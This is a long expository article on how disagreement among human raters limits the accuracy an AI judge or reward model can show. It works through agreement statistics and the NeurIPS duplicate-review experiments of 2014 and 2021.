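# What peer review reliability studies imply for the ceiling on AI preference evaluation

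## How disagreement between judges limits measured accuracy

Much of the work that people evaluate has no answer key. An editor deciding whether to accept a research paper, or a company comparing two chatbot answers, relies on the opinions of qualified people, who often disagree. The outcome therefore depends partly on who was asked. Researchers also often test a new judge (any person or program that scores work or picks the better of two pieces) by comparing its verdicts with people's, so those people's inconsistency limits the score the new judge can reach.

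Peer review is the oldest setting for this problem. Journals, conferences and funding agencies send each manuscript or proposal to a few specialists and use their scores to help decide. Researchers have measured disagreement in peer review better than in most fields, above all by sending the same papers to two independent committees. The problem also arises in artificial intelligence, where chatbot developers pay people to compare pairs of answers, and those people often disagree. Developers record each comparison as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, the format in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They use many such records to train a reward model to score answers as people would, then use its scores to train or select other models. An AI judge is a language model that does a similar job, and developers either prompt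 it for a verdict or train it further for the task.

Results in all of these settings are usually reported as the percentage of items on which the judge matched the reference label. This label is the verdict that researchers score the judge against, and it may come from one person, a majority, a committee or an answer key. Suppose that two experts, working separately, agree on two comparisons in three. A short calculation shows that an AI judge that sees only the two answers can then expect to match one expert's verdicts at most 79% of the time. Against the majority of five experts, 90% accuracy may or may not be possible, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the comparisons.

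### Agreement rate, kappa and reliability

The simplest measure of disagreement is the agreement rate: how often two people, judging independently, give the same verdict on the same item. Some of that agreement comes from chance. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees that picked papers by lottery would still agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²), mostly on rejections. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

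κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement rate and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Kappa is 0 for the two lotteries and 1 for perfect agreement. Two real committees that agreed on 70% of the papers would have a kappa of only 0.2.

Raw agreement and kappa can make the same data look quite different. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, pairs of people labelled 90 responses for violations of a rubric. They agreed on 88.9%, for a kappa of 0.76. The AI judge agreed with individual people on 86.7%, for a kappa of 0.71.

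Reliability is the usual measure of agreement on numerical scores, such as a reviewer's mark out of ten. It is the share of the variance in scores that independent judges of the same items have in common. If reviewers' marks have a reliability of 0.3, then 30% of the variance comes from differences between the papers and 70% from the reviewers and the occasion. Any two reviewers' marks would correlate at about 0.3.

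Developers routinely compare an AI judge's agreement with people to the agreement between people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) took the average kappa between people, 0.801, and classed an AI judge as human-like if its kappa with people fell within one standard deviation of that figure. The judges that passed had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) accepted three AI judges for use at scale because their kappas of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 lay within the range for pairs of human experts. However, those three kappas measure agreement with a label aggregated from five experts, which varies less than one expert's opinion. The kappas with individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88.

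Comparing an AI judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other is a reasonable test of whether the AI could stand in for one more person. It becomes misleading when readers take agreement between people as the best score available. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, traced that belief through journal articles, university lectures and textbook slides, although an earlier review had already found 20 systems that exceeded agreement between people. Their own evidence is a simulation in which two artificial annotators labelled items with a probability that depended on a single number, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. A model can agree with people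 more than they agree with each other because averaging over many labels leaves it with much less noise than a single person's verdicts contain.

Richie and colleagues also gave their annotators different thresholds, and the model could still score above the annotators' agreement with each other. It could score below that level if it lacked information that mattered a good deal to them.

### From agreement to the label ceiling

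Take a choice between two items, and let p be the share of qualified people who prefer the first. Two random people both pick the first with probability p² and both pick the second with probability (1 − p)². Over a whole set of comparisons, the agreement rate is therefore

A = average of p² + (1 − p)²

Now take a judge that always gives the consensus, the verdict that a very large number of qualified people would give. On each comparison it matches a random person with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Its expected score is the label ceiling:

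C = average of the larger of p and 1 − p

A judge that sees only the items cannot expect to be more accurate than one that always picks the consensus answer, because any other answer is less likely to match the label.

Researchers often know A without knowing C, so it helps to have limits on one in terms of the other. Write m for the larger of the two shares. Agreement on a comparison is m² + (1 − m)², which is never more than m² + m(1 − m), and that sum is simply m. So A never exceeds C. For the other limit, let d = 2m − 1 be the majority's margin, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Agreement is then (1 + d²)/2 and the consensus judge's expected score is (1 + d)/2. The average of d² is 2A − 1, and the average of a set of positive numbers is never more than the square root of the average of their squares. This gives

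A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling on measured accuracy equals the agreement rate between judges if they are either unanimous or evenly split on every comparison. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is highest if judges split in the same proportion on every comparison.

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published the inequality in 1967 for the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar known item. With unlimited data, copying that label amounts to asking a second person about the same item. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives a short proof that holds for every distribution of the data.

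To see the size of the effect, suppose people split 90 to 10 on half of the comparisons and 60 to 40 on the other half.

| Comparisons | Two people agree | Consensus judge against one person | Consensus judge against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 split | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 60/40 split | 52% | 60% | 68% |
| All | 67% | 75% | 84% |

The last column gives the probability that at least three of five random people take the popular side. With 25 people instead of five, the overall figure would be about 92%. The judge's verdicts never change, so its score rises from 75% to 92% only because more people contribute to each reference label. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how many people contributed to each label.

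The same arithmetic applies to the question about 90% accuracy. With an agreement rate of two in three, the ceiling is between 67% and 79% against one person's label, and between 67% and 93% against a majority of five. The ceiling is 67% in both cases if a third of the comparisons are unanimous and the rest are coin tosses. Adding voters doesn't raise it, because the majority vote on those remaining comparisons is also random. The ceiling is highest if every comparison splits 79 to 21, since a majority of five then picks the more popular side about 93% of the time.

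The best achievable accuracy on real data can be close to the upper limit. In *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness*, Zhou, Schockaert and Shah (2019) asked people which of two chains of word associations seemed more natural, and put 59 of the questions to 16 people each. The splits they list imply that two people agreed about 60% of the time. A judge that always gave the majority's choice would have scored 70.1%, against an upper limit of about 72%. Their trained model reached 68.2% on a separate set of pairs with one answer each. This looks superhuman compared with the 60% agreement rate, but it is close to the ceiling, so the model seems to have learned most of what it could from the labels. On the 59 questions, it made more mistakes where people were more divided. It matched the majority on all 11 questions with a split of 14 to 2 or wider,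 but on only 5 of the 11 that split 9 to 7.

The limits can also be expressed as kappa. When both verdicts are equally common, as when the two answers appear in random order, chance agreement is one half and kappa equals 2A − 1. The highest kappa that a judge can reach with one person then lies between κ and √κ. For the simulated annotators of Richie and colleagues, this range is 0.16 to 0.40, and the model's kappa of 0.35 is within it.

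*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether chatbots give up correct positions when users challenge them, reports a kappa of 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the AI judge and people. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous labels rather than to any systematic failure of the judge. But if the two verdicts were about equally common, a better judge might have reached a kappa of up to 0.63 with people. The two people also had only 30 items in common, so the kappa between them has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way. The data are too imprecise to show whether the judge is at its ceiling or well short of it.

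### Estimating the ceiling from several labels per item

With many labels on each item, researchers can estimate C directly. In machine-learning theory, the shortfall, 1 − C, is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates it by averaging the smaller of p and 1 − p over the items. The method needs only the proportions of people who chose each label, not a model or the items themselves.

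Ishida and colleagues tested their method of estimating the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs for which another group had collected about 50 human labels per image. An image classifier's error was below the estimated minimum in all four versions of the task. This happened because the classifier was scored against the original labels, which began with search terms for full-size pictures, while the estimate used the later labels, from people who saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure of what they showed. When the classifier was scored against the later labels, its error rose to the estimated minimum or slightly above. A ceiling estimated from one set of labels therefore does not carry over to labels made for the same items under different conditions.

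Their application to peer review needs similar care. For papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2023, they estimated a lowest possible error of 6.8% to 9.6%. If this error sets the label ceiling, a judge of research papers could exceed 90% accuracy. The calculation converts the reviewers' scores for each paper into a probability of acceptance and assumes that the final decision is a random draw with that probability. It therefore measures only the uncertainty that remained after those reviewers had scored the paper. Whether other reviewers would have given different scores is the larger part of the question, and the experiments with two committees matter because they address it.

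Most preference data have far fewer than 50 labels per item, and the ceiling then looks too high because small samples look more lopsided than the population behind them. In the example of 90/10 and 60/40 splits, where the true ceiling is 75%, averaging the larger observed share would give 83.5% with three labels per comparison and about 80% with five. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that the bias is always in this direction. They also showed that it shrinks in proportion to the number of labels where people clearly favour one side, but only in proportion to the square root of that number near an even split. For the photographs, with 50 labels each and very little ambiguity, the bias is under 0.3 percentage points. Two independent labels per item are enough to estimate the agreement rate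 without bias, so when labels are sparse, the limits on C that follow from A are usually the safer figures to report.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows that the estimated ceiling on accuracy can depend heavily on the estimator. The study used online comments that people had labelled by emotion, with an average of between three and four labels per comment. For a seven-way classification, different estimators put the lowest possible error between 26% and 39%, and one estimate that tried to remove the effect of careless labelling put it at 20%. The classifier under test had an error of 39%, so it had either reached the ceiling or could still improve substantially, depending on the estimator. Inoshita defends only the claim that at least a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

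### Ceilings for numerical scores

Reviewers' marks and five-point ratings need a different calculation. Treat each score as the item's consensus score plus noise, which is variation between judges that averages out as researchers ask more of them. Averaging k judges leaves the differences between items alone and divides the variance of the noise by k. If a single score has reliability r₁, the average of k scores has reliability

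rₖ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

The Spearman-Brown formula gives rₖ, the expected correlation between two independent averages of k scores. A judge that always gave the exact consensus score would add no noise of its own, so its correlation with one such average would be √rₖ, the highest possible. For a judge whose scores correlate less than perfectly with the consensus, the measured correlation is its true correlation with the consensus multiplied by √rₖ.

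*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside peer review and chatbots. The researchers collected 3,669 ratings of how safe people would feel in 494 street scenes in the English town of Huddersfield. To measure reliability, they repeatedly split each image's raters into two random halves, correlated the two sets of averages, and used the Spearman-Brown formula to correct for the halved number of raters. A single rating had a reliability of just 0.138. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the mean rating has a reliability of about 0.54, which puts the ceiling at about 0.74. This ceiling is approximate because a few images had more than 60 ratings and most had about five. For an image with five ratings, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.67.

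Their program's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.262. Dividing by the ceiling gives an estimated correlation with the consensus of about 0.36, so noisy ratings account for some of the poor result and the program for most of it. A second program, 44% better on the benchmark used for development, did no better in the field (0.250). Parkinson and colleagues suggest that an external constraint may have limited both programs. Disagreement between raters cannot be that constraint, because both programs were far below the limit that this disagreement sets.

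The square root also affects how close AI judges appear to the ceiling. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of task quality correlated with individual people's at 0.418, while people's ratings correlated with each other's at 0.474. The paper reports this as 88% of the human level. But the ceiling for correlation with one person's ratings is √0.474, or about 0.69, and the AI judges reached about 61% of it.

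Many benchmarks report pairwise accuracy (how often a judge puts the better of two items first) instead of a correlation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation ρ converts to

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

For two random items, the judge gets the pair right when the difference between its two scores has the same sign as the difference between the two reference scores. After standardisation, the pair can be pictured as a random direction on a circle. Each difference is positive on one half of the circle, and the two halves are offset by an angle of arccos(ρ). The signs therefore disagree on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, which makes the judge's accuracy 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. Accuracy rises nonlinearly from 50% at a correlation of 0 to 100% at a correlation of 1, with 67% at 0.5 and 76% at 0.74.

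The table combines the three formulas for some typical reliabilities.

| Reliability of one score | Two people order a pair the same way | Ceiling against one person | Highest correlation with the average of five | Ceiling against the average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 65% | 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 68% | 0.83 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 75% | 0.91 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 82% | 0.96 | 91% |

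At a reliability of 0.5, two judges agree on two-thirds of pairs, and the ceiling on accuracy measured against one of them is 75%, almost exactly as in the example with two kinds of split. The conversion is approximate, to within a few points, because scores on a short scale produce ties and do not follow a normal distribution. It also assumes that pairs are chosen at random. The ceiling will be lower on a benchmark that selects pairs of similar quality and higher on one that selects obvious contrasts.

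### How a judge can score above the ceiling

All these results assume that labellers judge independently and come from one pool, and that the judge under test does not know who labelled which item. Reviewers who read each other's reports before scoring will agree more than independent reviewers, so their apparent reliability will be too high.

The condition about who labelled the item is easy to violate. Suppose the 60/40 comparisons in the example divide people into two stable camps, one that likes brief answers and one that likes thorough ones. A judge given each labeller's camp could predict all of those verdicts, and its overall score would rise from 75% to 95%. Real data show a weaker form of this effect. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), using raters' demographics or survey answers improved predictions of their individual ratings by 10%. An earlier model, which the paper uses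 for comparison, had an average error of 0.81 points when given only demographics and 0.61 points when also given the rater's identity.

If the same few contractors labelled both the training set and the test set, an AI judge can learn their habits from the labels, even without their names. It can also learn their shared bias, meaning an error that many judges make in the same direction. For example, if the contractors favour long answers more than other qualified people do, a judge that has learned this preference will score higher on the test. It can then score higher than the wider population's consensus would, even though the preference makes it a worse guide to that consensus.

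The model may also have fitted accidents in the labels. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) raises this problem for a dataset for detecting controversial topics, arguing that once a classifier does better than a reasonable simulation of a human, researchers can no longer conclude that it is actually better. Inoshita treats any score clearly above the ceiling as a warning sign, and would have researchers check for leaked test labels, an overly strict ceiling estimate or a mismatch between the labels before claiming superhuman performance.

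### Noise, taste and shared bias

The reference label determines whether the gap between the ceiling and 100% is irreducible, as researchers often call it. If the label is a majority vote, adding raters shrinks the gap, from 25 points with one rater to 16 with five and 8 with twenty-five in the example above. With enough raters it approaches zero, unless people are evenly split on some comparisons. If the label is the next individual user's preference, the gap stays at 25 points however many people the researchers have asked, because on half of the comparisons four people in ten prefer the less popular answer.

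Some raters may disagree with the consensus because they misread the question or clicked too quickly, and clearer instructions or more careful raters would reduce these errors. Others may want a different kind of answer, in which case the consensus verdict is wrong for them and no improvement in labelling will change this. One label per comparison cannot separate the two explanations, but asking the same people twice would help, since careless choices are more likely to change than settled preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly objects that a reward model trained on pooled preferences cannot distinguish a comparison on which everybody agrees from one that splits people evenly.

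Close comparisons also make it hard to identify careless raters. On a comparison that splits raters 60/40, a rater who always gave the majority answer would match a random colleague 60% of the time, and one who tossed a coin would match 50%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) derives the general result that when most comparisons are near an even split, diligent and lazy annotators produce statistically similar labels, so an employer needs a large audit to distinguish them.

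Shared bias is the more serious problem, because none of these statistics reveal it. If reviewers as a group undervalue negative results, even a panel of a hundred will consistently do so. Their shared bias raises both the agreement rate and the ceiling, and a judge that has learned the same bias gets an excellent score. AI judges can share biases too, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* warns against treating their agreement with each other as evidence that they agree with people.

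Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out what human labels can establish about accuracy when nobody observes the true answers. Two people who are both right must agree. So if one person being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, the average person's accuracy can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate. If people agree 67% of the time, the average person is right at most 82% of the time, and people who share a bias may be right much less often.

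The same paper gives a lower limit for the model's accuracy, which is at least as high as its agreement with the human labels. Together, the two limits can show that a model is more accurate than the average person even when the true answers are unknown. Xu and colleagues cite work from 1970 in which a simple model trained to imitate experts' predictions was more accurate than the experts. But the lower limit depends on its own assumption, that when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. A model trained on labels with the same bias is likely to violate this assumption.

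## Two committees, the same papers: the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021

When two committees independently review the same papers, their disagreements show how much a decision depends on who made it. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, ran this experiment in 2014 and 2021, each time with about 10% of the submissions. A few reviewers score each paper, and an area chair, a senior researcher who leads their discussion, recommends a decision. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions.

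Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the 2014 programme and selected 170 of its 1,678 submissions for review by two separate committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, but chose some members by hand so that both had experts in every area. Four papers dropped out during the process, leaving 166. Cortes and Lawrence revisited the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

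The 2021 chairs wanted to know whether decisions had become less consistent as the conference grew. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe assigning two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each selected paper, then splitting these people at random between two copies of the paper. Nobody on either committee knew the other copy existed. The results cover the 882 papers still under review when authors received their first reviews.

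| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| One accepted, the other did not | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |

The 580 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. These count as agreements even though no committee reached a decision. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes them, which raises the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 26.6%, close to the 25.9% found in 2014.

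One-sided replies from authors can explain very few of the 203 split verdicts. Authors saw both sets of reviews, and for 50 papers they replied only to the more favourable set. The conference generally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, so a paper with a split verdict would usually have got in, but only two of those 50 did. Authors who answered both sets may still have put more effort into one, which could have pushed the two verdicts apart.

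### Why 23% disagreement means half the accepted papers

The 2021 result is often summarized by saying that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, or that half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review process again. Both figures come from the 203 papers on which the committees disagreed. Those are 23.0% of all 882 papers, most of which both committees rejected, but 50.6% of the 401 acceptances (206 by one committee and 195 by the other). In general, if two committees disagree on a fraction D of the papers and each accepts a fraction a, then D/(2a) of the accepted papers would change.

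If two committees each accepted 22.7% of the papers at random, they would disagree on 35.1% of all papers on average, and each would reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees' figures are about 35% lower on both measures, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. Kappa is 0.33 for the 2014 table and 0.31 for the 2021 table without the withdrawn papers.

People misread the 2014 result when it came out. In the notes for a 2024 talk, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, Lawrence recalls that before reviewing began, Cortes forecast a disagreement rate of 25% and he forecast 20%, so the observed 25.9% was unsurprising to at least one of them. In a blog post that December, the computer scientist Eric Price pointed out that this rate meant the committees disagreed on most of the papers they accepted. Price put the share at 57%, although most people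 at the conference had expected about 30%. John Langford, writing in Communications of the ACM in January 2015, called this share the "arbitrariness" of the process and put it at about 60%.

Both estimates were too high. They were based on an acceptance rate of about 22%, the target for the whole conference, but the committees accepted 43 and 44 of the 166 duplicated papers, or 26%. About 49% of their acceptances would have changed if the other committee had decided.

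The 2014 sample was also small. Cortes and Lawrence report a 95% interval of 38% to 64% for accept precision, the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepted. Huang calculates an interval of 43% to 55% for 2021. The two results agree well, but the 2014 interval is too wide to rule out a moderate change in consistency between the experiments.

The previous section's limits on the label ceiling apply to committees as well as to individual people. The 2021 committees agreed on 77% of papers, so a judge that always gave the verdict most committees would give could match one committee on between 77% and 87% of them.

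Two models in Price's post help explain this range. In one, committees reliably reject half of the submissions and toss a coin for the rest. Two such committees would disagree on 25% of papers, about as often as in 2014, and no judge could expect to match a committee more than 75% of the time. In the other, each paper has a true score, reviewers' marks scatter around it, and the committee accepts the papers with the highest averages. Many papers are then likely but not certain to get a particular verdict, so the ceiling is higher. The accept and reject counts fit either model, so a more exact estimate of the ceiling requires the reviewers' scores.

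### A model of the scores, and a test of it

Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's mark out of ten as a sum:

score = paper quality + reviewer offset + personal opinion

Paper quality is the part of the score that all reviewers of a paper share. The offset is a reviewer's leniency or severity, which is the same for every paper they mark. Personal opinion is the remainder, one reviewer's reaction to one paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for offsets and 1.27 for opinion.

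Because each reviewer marks several papers, organisers can estimate each reviewer's offset and subtract it. The calibrated scores have a variance of 2.55, and paper quality accounts for 50.2% of it. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the other half was subjective. That half includes both careless readings and settled differences in taste, which can't be separated because each reviewer marked a paper only once.

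The model's variances come mostly from comparing reviewers on the same committee, so the duplicated papers, which two committees scored, can test it. The two committees' average calibrated scores correlated at 0.55, which Cortes and Lawrence found consistent with the model's 0.502. Lawrence makes the same argument in the slides of the 2024 talk, citing the "roughly 50% correlation" to support the claim that the score is half subjective.

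However, 0.502 is the correlation that the model implies between two single reviewers, and 0.55 is a correlation between averages. Averaging cancels some of the personal opinion, so averages should correlate more strongly. Cortes and Lawrence do not report the corresponding prediction, but it follows from their variances. For committees of three it is

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

This prediction is well above the observed 0.55. The 2014 papers had about 3.6 reviews each, which raises the prediction to 0.78. With three reviewers, leaving the offsets in the scores would lower it only to 0.72. Sampling error is also too small to explain the gap, since with 166 papers the 95% interval around 0.55 runs from about 0.43 to 0.65.

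The decisions also fit the lower correlation better. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with half-subjective scores, a second committee accepted 61% to 63% of the first committee's choices. That range is just inside the 2014 interval but outside the 2021 interval. If scores follow a normal distribution and each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, a correlation of 0.55 implies that the committees would share 51% of their choices. The real committees shared 51% in 2014 and 49% in 2021.

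Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, noticed the mismatch while building a simulation of NeurIPS. To reproduce the correlation of 0.55 with three reviewers, they had to set the variance of the noise in one review at 2.45 times the variance of paper quality. In the 2014 estimates, the two variances are about equal. They used the larger figure and did not explain the difference.

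Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other. Huang found a similar gap when estimating committee consistency from ICLR's public review scores. A model fitted to the agreement among each paper's reviewers implied a correlation of 0.67 between committees of four, while the 2021 NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.586. Huang suggests that reviewers move towards each other's scores during discussion, and that the model then counts their agreement as paper quality. The two figures come from different conferences, so differences in the papers could explain part of the gap.

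If influence within committees accounts for the whole gap in 2014, about 0.34 of the 1.28 that Cortes and Lawrence assigned to paper quality, or a little over a quarter, would instead be due to the particular committee.

The timing neither confirms this explanation nor rules it out. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014), Lawrence's post describing the calibration model, is dated 2 August, two days before authors received their reviews. If the variances date from then, the long discussion after the authors' replies cannot have affected them. But under the timetable, reviewers had already had almost two weeks to discuss papers and revise their reviews.

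In 2021 the correlation between the two committees' scores was 0.575 before the authors replied and 0.586 at the end. Weeks of discussion therefore did little to bring the committees' scores closer together, though they may have changed agreement within each committee.

Huang also considers randomness in the area chairs' final decisions. This might explain why committees accept different papers, but it cannot lower a correlation between scores that reviewers gave before those decisions. The cause of the 2014 gap is still unknown.

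### Ceilings implied by the two experiments

The measured correlation between committees is a better basis for a ceiling than the fitted variances, because it shows directly what separate groups of reviewers have in common. The Spearman-Brown formula, run in reverse, gives the reliability of one review:

0.55 / (3 − 2 × 0.55) = 0.29

Converting the correlations into pairwise accuracy, as in the previous section, gives the ceilings below for choosing the better of two randomly selected papers.

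| Scores | Reviewers assumed per committee | Correlation between committees | Reliability of one review | Two reviewers agree | Ceiling against one reviewer | Ceiling against a committee's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, calibrated | 3 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 59% | 68% | 77% |
| 2021, initial | 3 | 0.575 | 0.31 | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 2021, final | 3 | 0.586 | 0.32 | 60% | 69% | 78% |
| 2021, final | 4 | 0.586 | 0.26 | 58% | 67% | 78% |

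Two reviewers who disagree on four in ten pairs of papers agree only modestly more often than chance. A judge that knew the consensus exactly would still be marked wrong on almost a third of pairs when scored against one reviewer, and on more than a fifth when scored against a committee's average.

The last two rows differ because the number of reviewers per paper in 2021 is uncertain. Huang infers four from a public collection of reviews, but it is unclear how its compilers chose the papers. For 2014, using 3.6 reviews per paper instead of three lowers the reliability of a single review to 0.25.

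Influence between reviewers matters more. If it explains the whole gap in the 2014 data, reviewers from different committees correlate at about 0.37, and the ceiling against one reviewer is 71% instead of 68%. The ceiling against a committee's average is 77% either way, because it follows from the measured correlation, not from how the noise divides within a committee.

Accept and reject decisions need a separate calculation. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a committee of three accepted 63% of the papers that truly belonged in the top quarter. A judge that knew the consensus and accepted exactly that top quarter would agree with the committee on 63% of the papers the judge accepted and on about 82% of all decisions. The latter figure is near the middle of the range consistent with the 2021 table.

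Plain accuracy overstates the performance of any judge that rejects most papers, so researchers often use balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of accepted and rejected papers that a judge classifies correctly. The same ideal judge, which knows the consensus perfectly, would have a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while the 2021 committees scored about 66% against each other, excluding withdrawn papers. The gap is only about nine points because most of the apparent error in both cases comes from the committee whose decisions serve as the reference labels.

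These ceilings are much lower than the 90% or more that Ishida and colleagues' estimate for ICLR seemed to imply, because they account for the effect of sending a paper to different reviewers.

The two experiments are also getting old. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), a session at that year's NeurIPS conference, still relied on them for its evidence on variance in reviewing. In October 2026 Huang described them as the only direct measurements, and a month later Arbuzov and colleagues did not mention a third. By then NeurIPS had received 30,709 submissions in a year, more than three times as many as in 2021.

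Huang estimates indirectly that two ICLR committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend at the number of reviewers the conference actually used. These estimates are probably somewhat low, because the same method gave 21.9% for the conditions of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with four reviewers, where the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision.

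### What the committees disagreed about

Many of the split decisions in 2021 were on borderline papers. Area chairs had to record whether they were sure of each decision or would accept moving it up or down. Disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if a split counts as agreement whenever the area chair who accepted the paper was willing to downgrade it or the one who rejected it was willing to upgrade it. Some of that drop comes from the looser definition of agreement, which would also make random committees look more consistent.

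Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the different decisions. In 48% of the answers, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. The answers covered 99 of the 203 papers, and both committees replied for only 18 of those, so the survey is weak evidence of how often the two committees saw a dispute the same way.

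For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite verdicts. The survey comments describe disputes about how valuable a contribution was, and cases in which one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

A later analysis of the same reviews suggests that reviewers often missed issues. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to split the reviews into individual claims and match those that raised the same issue. Only 34.3% of the claims had a match in the other committee's reviews, and 81% of the distinct issues appeared in only one review. They estimate that one reviewer mentions about 6% of the issues that a long series of reviewers would eventually raise.

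The language model also judged that the papers clearly refuted 18.2% of the claims concrete enough to check. That figure may be too high because the check used the final versions, where authors could have fixed problems that reviewers had correctly identified.

How the gap between the ceiling and 100% could shrink depends on why reviewers disagree. If one reviewer notices a broken proof that another misses, more time or a better search for errors would bring their scores together, but if they understand a paper equally well and value it differently, only averaging over more reviewers will help. The experiments do not show how much of the personal-opinion variance comes from each source, although Liu and colleagues make a fairly strong case that limited attention accounts for a substantial part of it.

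The committees agreed least about the very best papers. NeurIPS gives its most highly rated papers a talk, either a full oral presentation or a short spotlight. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for this and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Chance alone would have produced about one. The same pattern appears when the acceptance line moves:

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted list that would change | Improvement on chance |
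|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All except posters that could move down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Also rejections that could move up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

For talks, the senior chairs also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which added another source of disagreement. If the committees had chosen talks by the reviewers' average scores alone, they would have shared about a quarter of their choices instead of a ninth. Even so, a ceiling calculated for random pairs of papers is too high for a test built from excellent papers, where differences in quality are small and judgments depend mostly on reviewers' opinions.

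### Agreement between committees and the quality of papers

The ceilings describe how well a judge could predict NeurIPS reviewers, who might be wrong about the papers. For outside evidence, Cortes and Lawrence traced where the rejected papers eventually appeared and, seven years after the conference, compared each paper's calibrated score with a measure based on its citation count. The correlation was 0.22 for rejected papers and 0.05 for accepted ones.

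We should expect part of this difference, because accepted papers' scores fall in a narrow, fairly high range, which weakens the correlation. If scores and citations were normally distributed and correlated at 0.30 across all submissions, the correlation would be about 0.22 among the rejected three-quarters and 0.15 among the accepted quarter. With about 400 accepted papers, the correlation of 0.05 has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so the narrow range could just about explain the result.

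Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since they depend on a topic's popularity and an author's reputation. Even so, an AI judge that reproduced the 2014 scores perfectly would have been almost no help in predicting which accepted papers other researchers would cite.

Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions are not necessarily correct. Langford had made the same point in 2015 with a deliberately silly rule that accepts every paper whose checksum, a number computed from the contents of its file, ends in two binary zeros. Any two committees using this rule would agree perfectly, but they would accept about a quarter of the papers without regard to merit.

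A preference that reviewers share can have a similar but milder effect. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who all gave some credit for polished presentation, which in their model was unrelated to a paper's quality. When presentation contributed half as much variance as quality, two committees shared 56% of their accepted papers instead of 50%, and a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% had a 66% chance of acceptance instead of 75%.

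## Journals, grant panels and the calibration of reviewers

The correlations between NeurIPS committees imply that a single review has a reliability of roughly 0.25 to 0.32. Studies of journals and funding agencies have found much the same level of disagreement, even though machine-learning conferences have grown so quickly that one might expect their reviewers to be less consistent.

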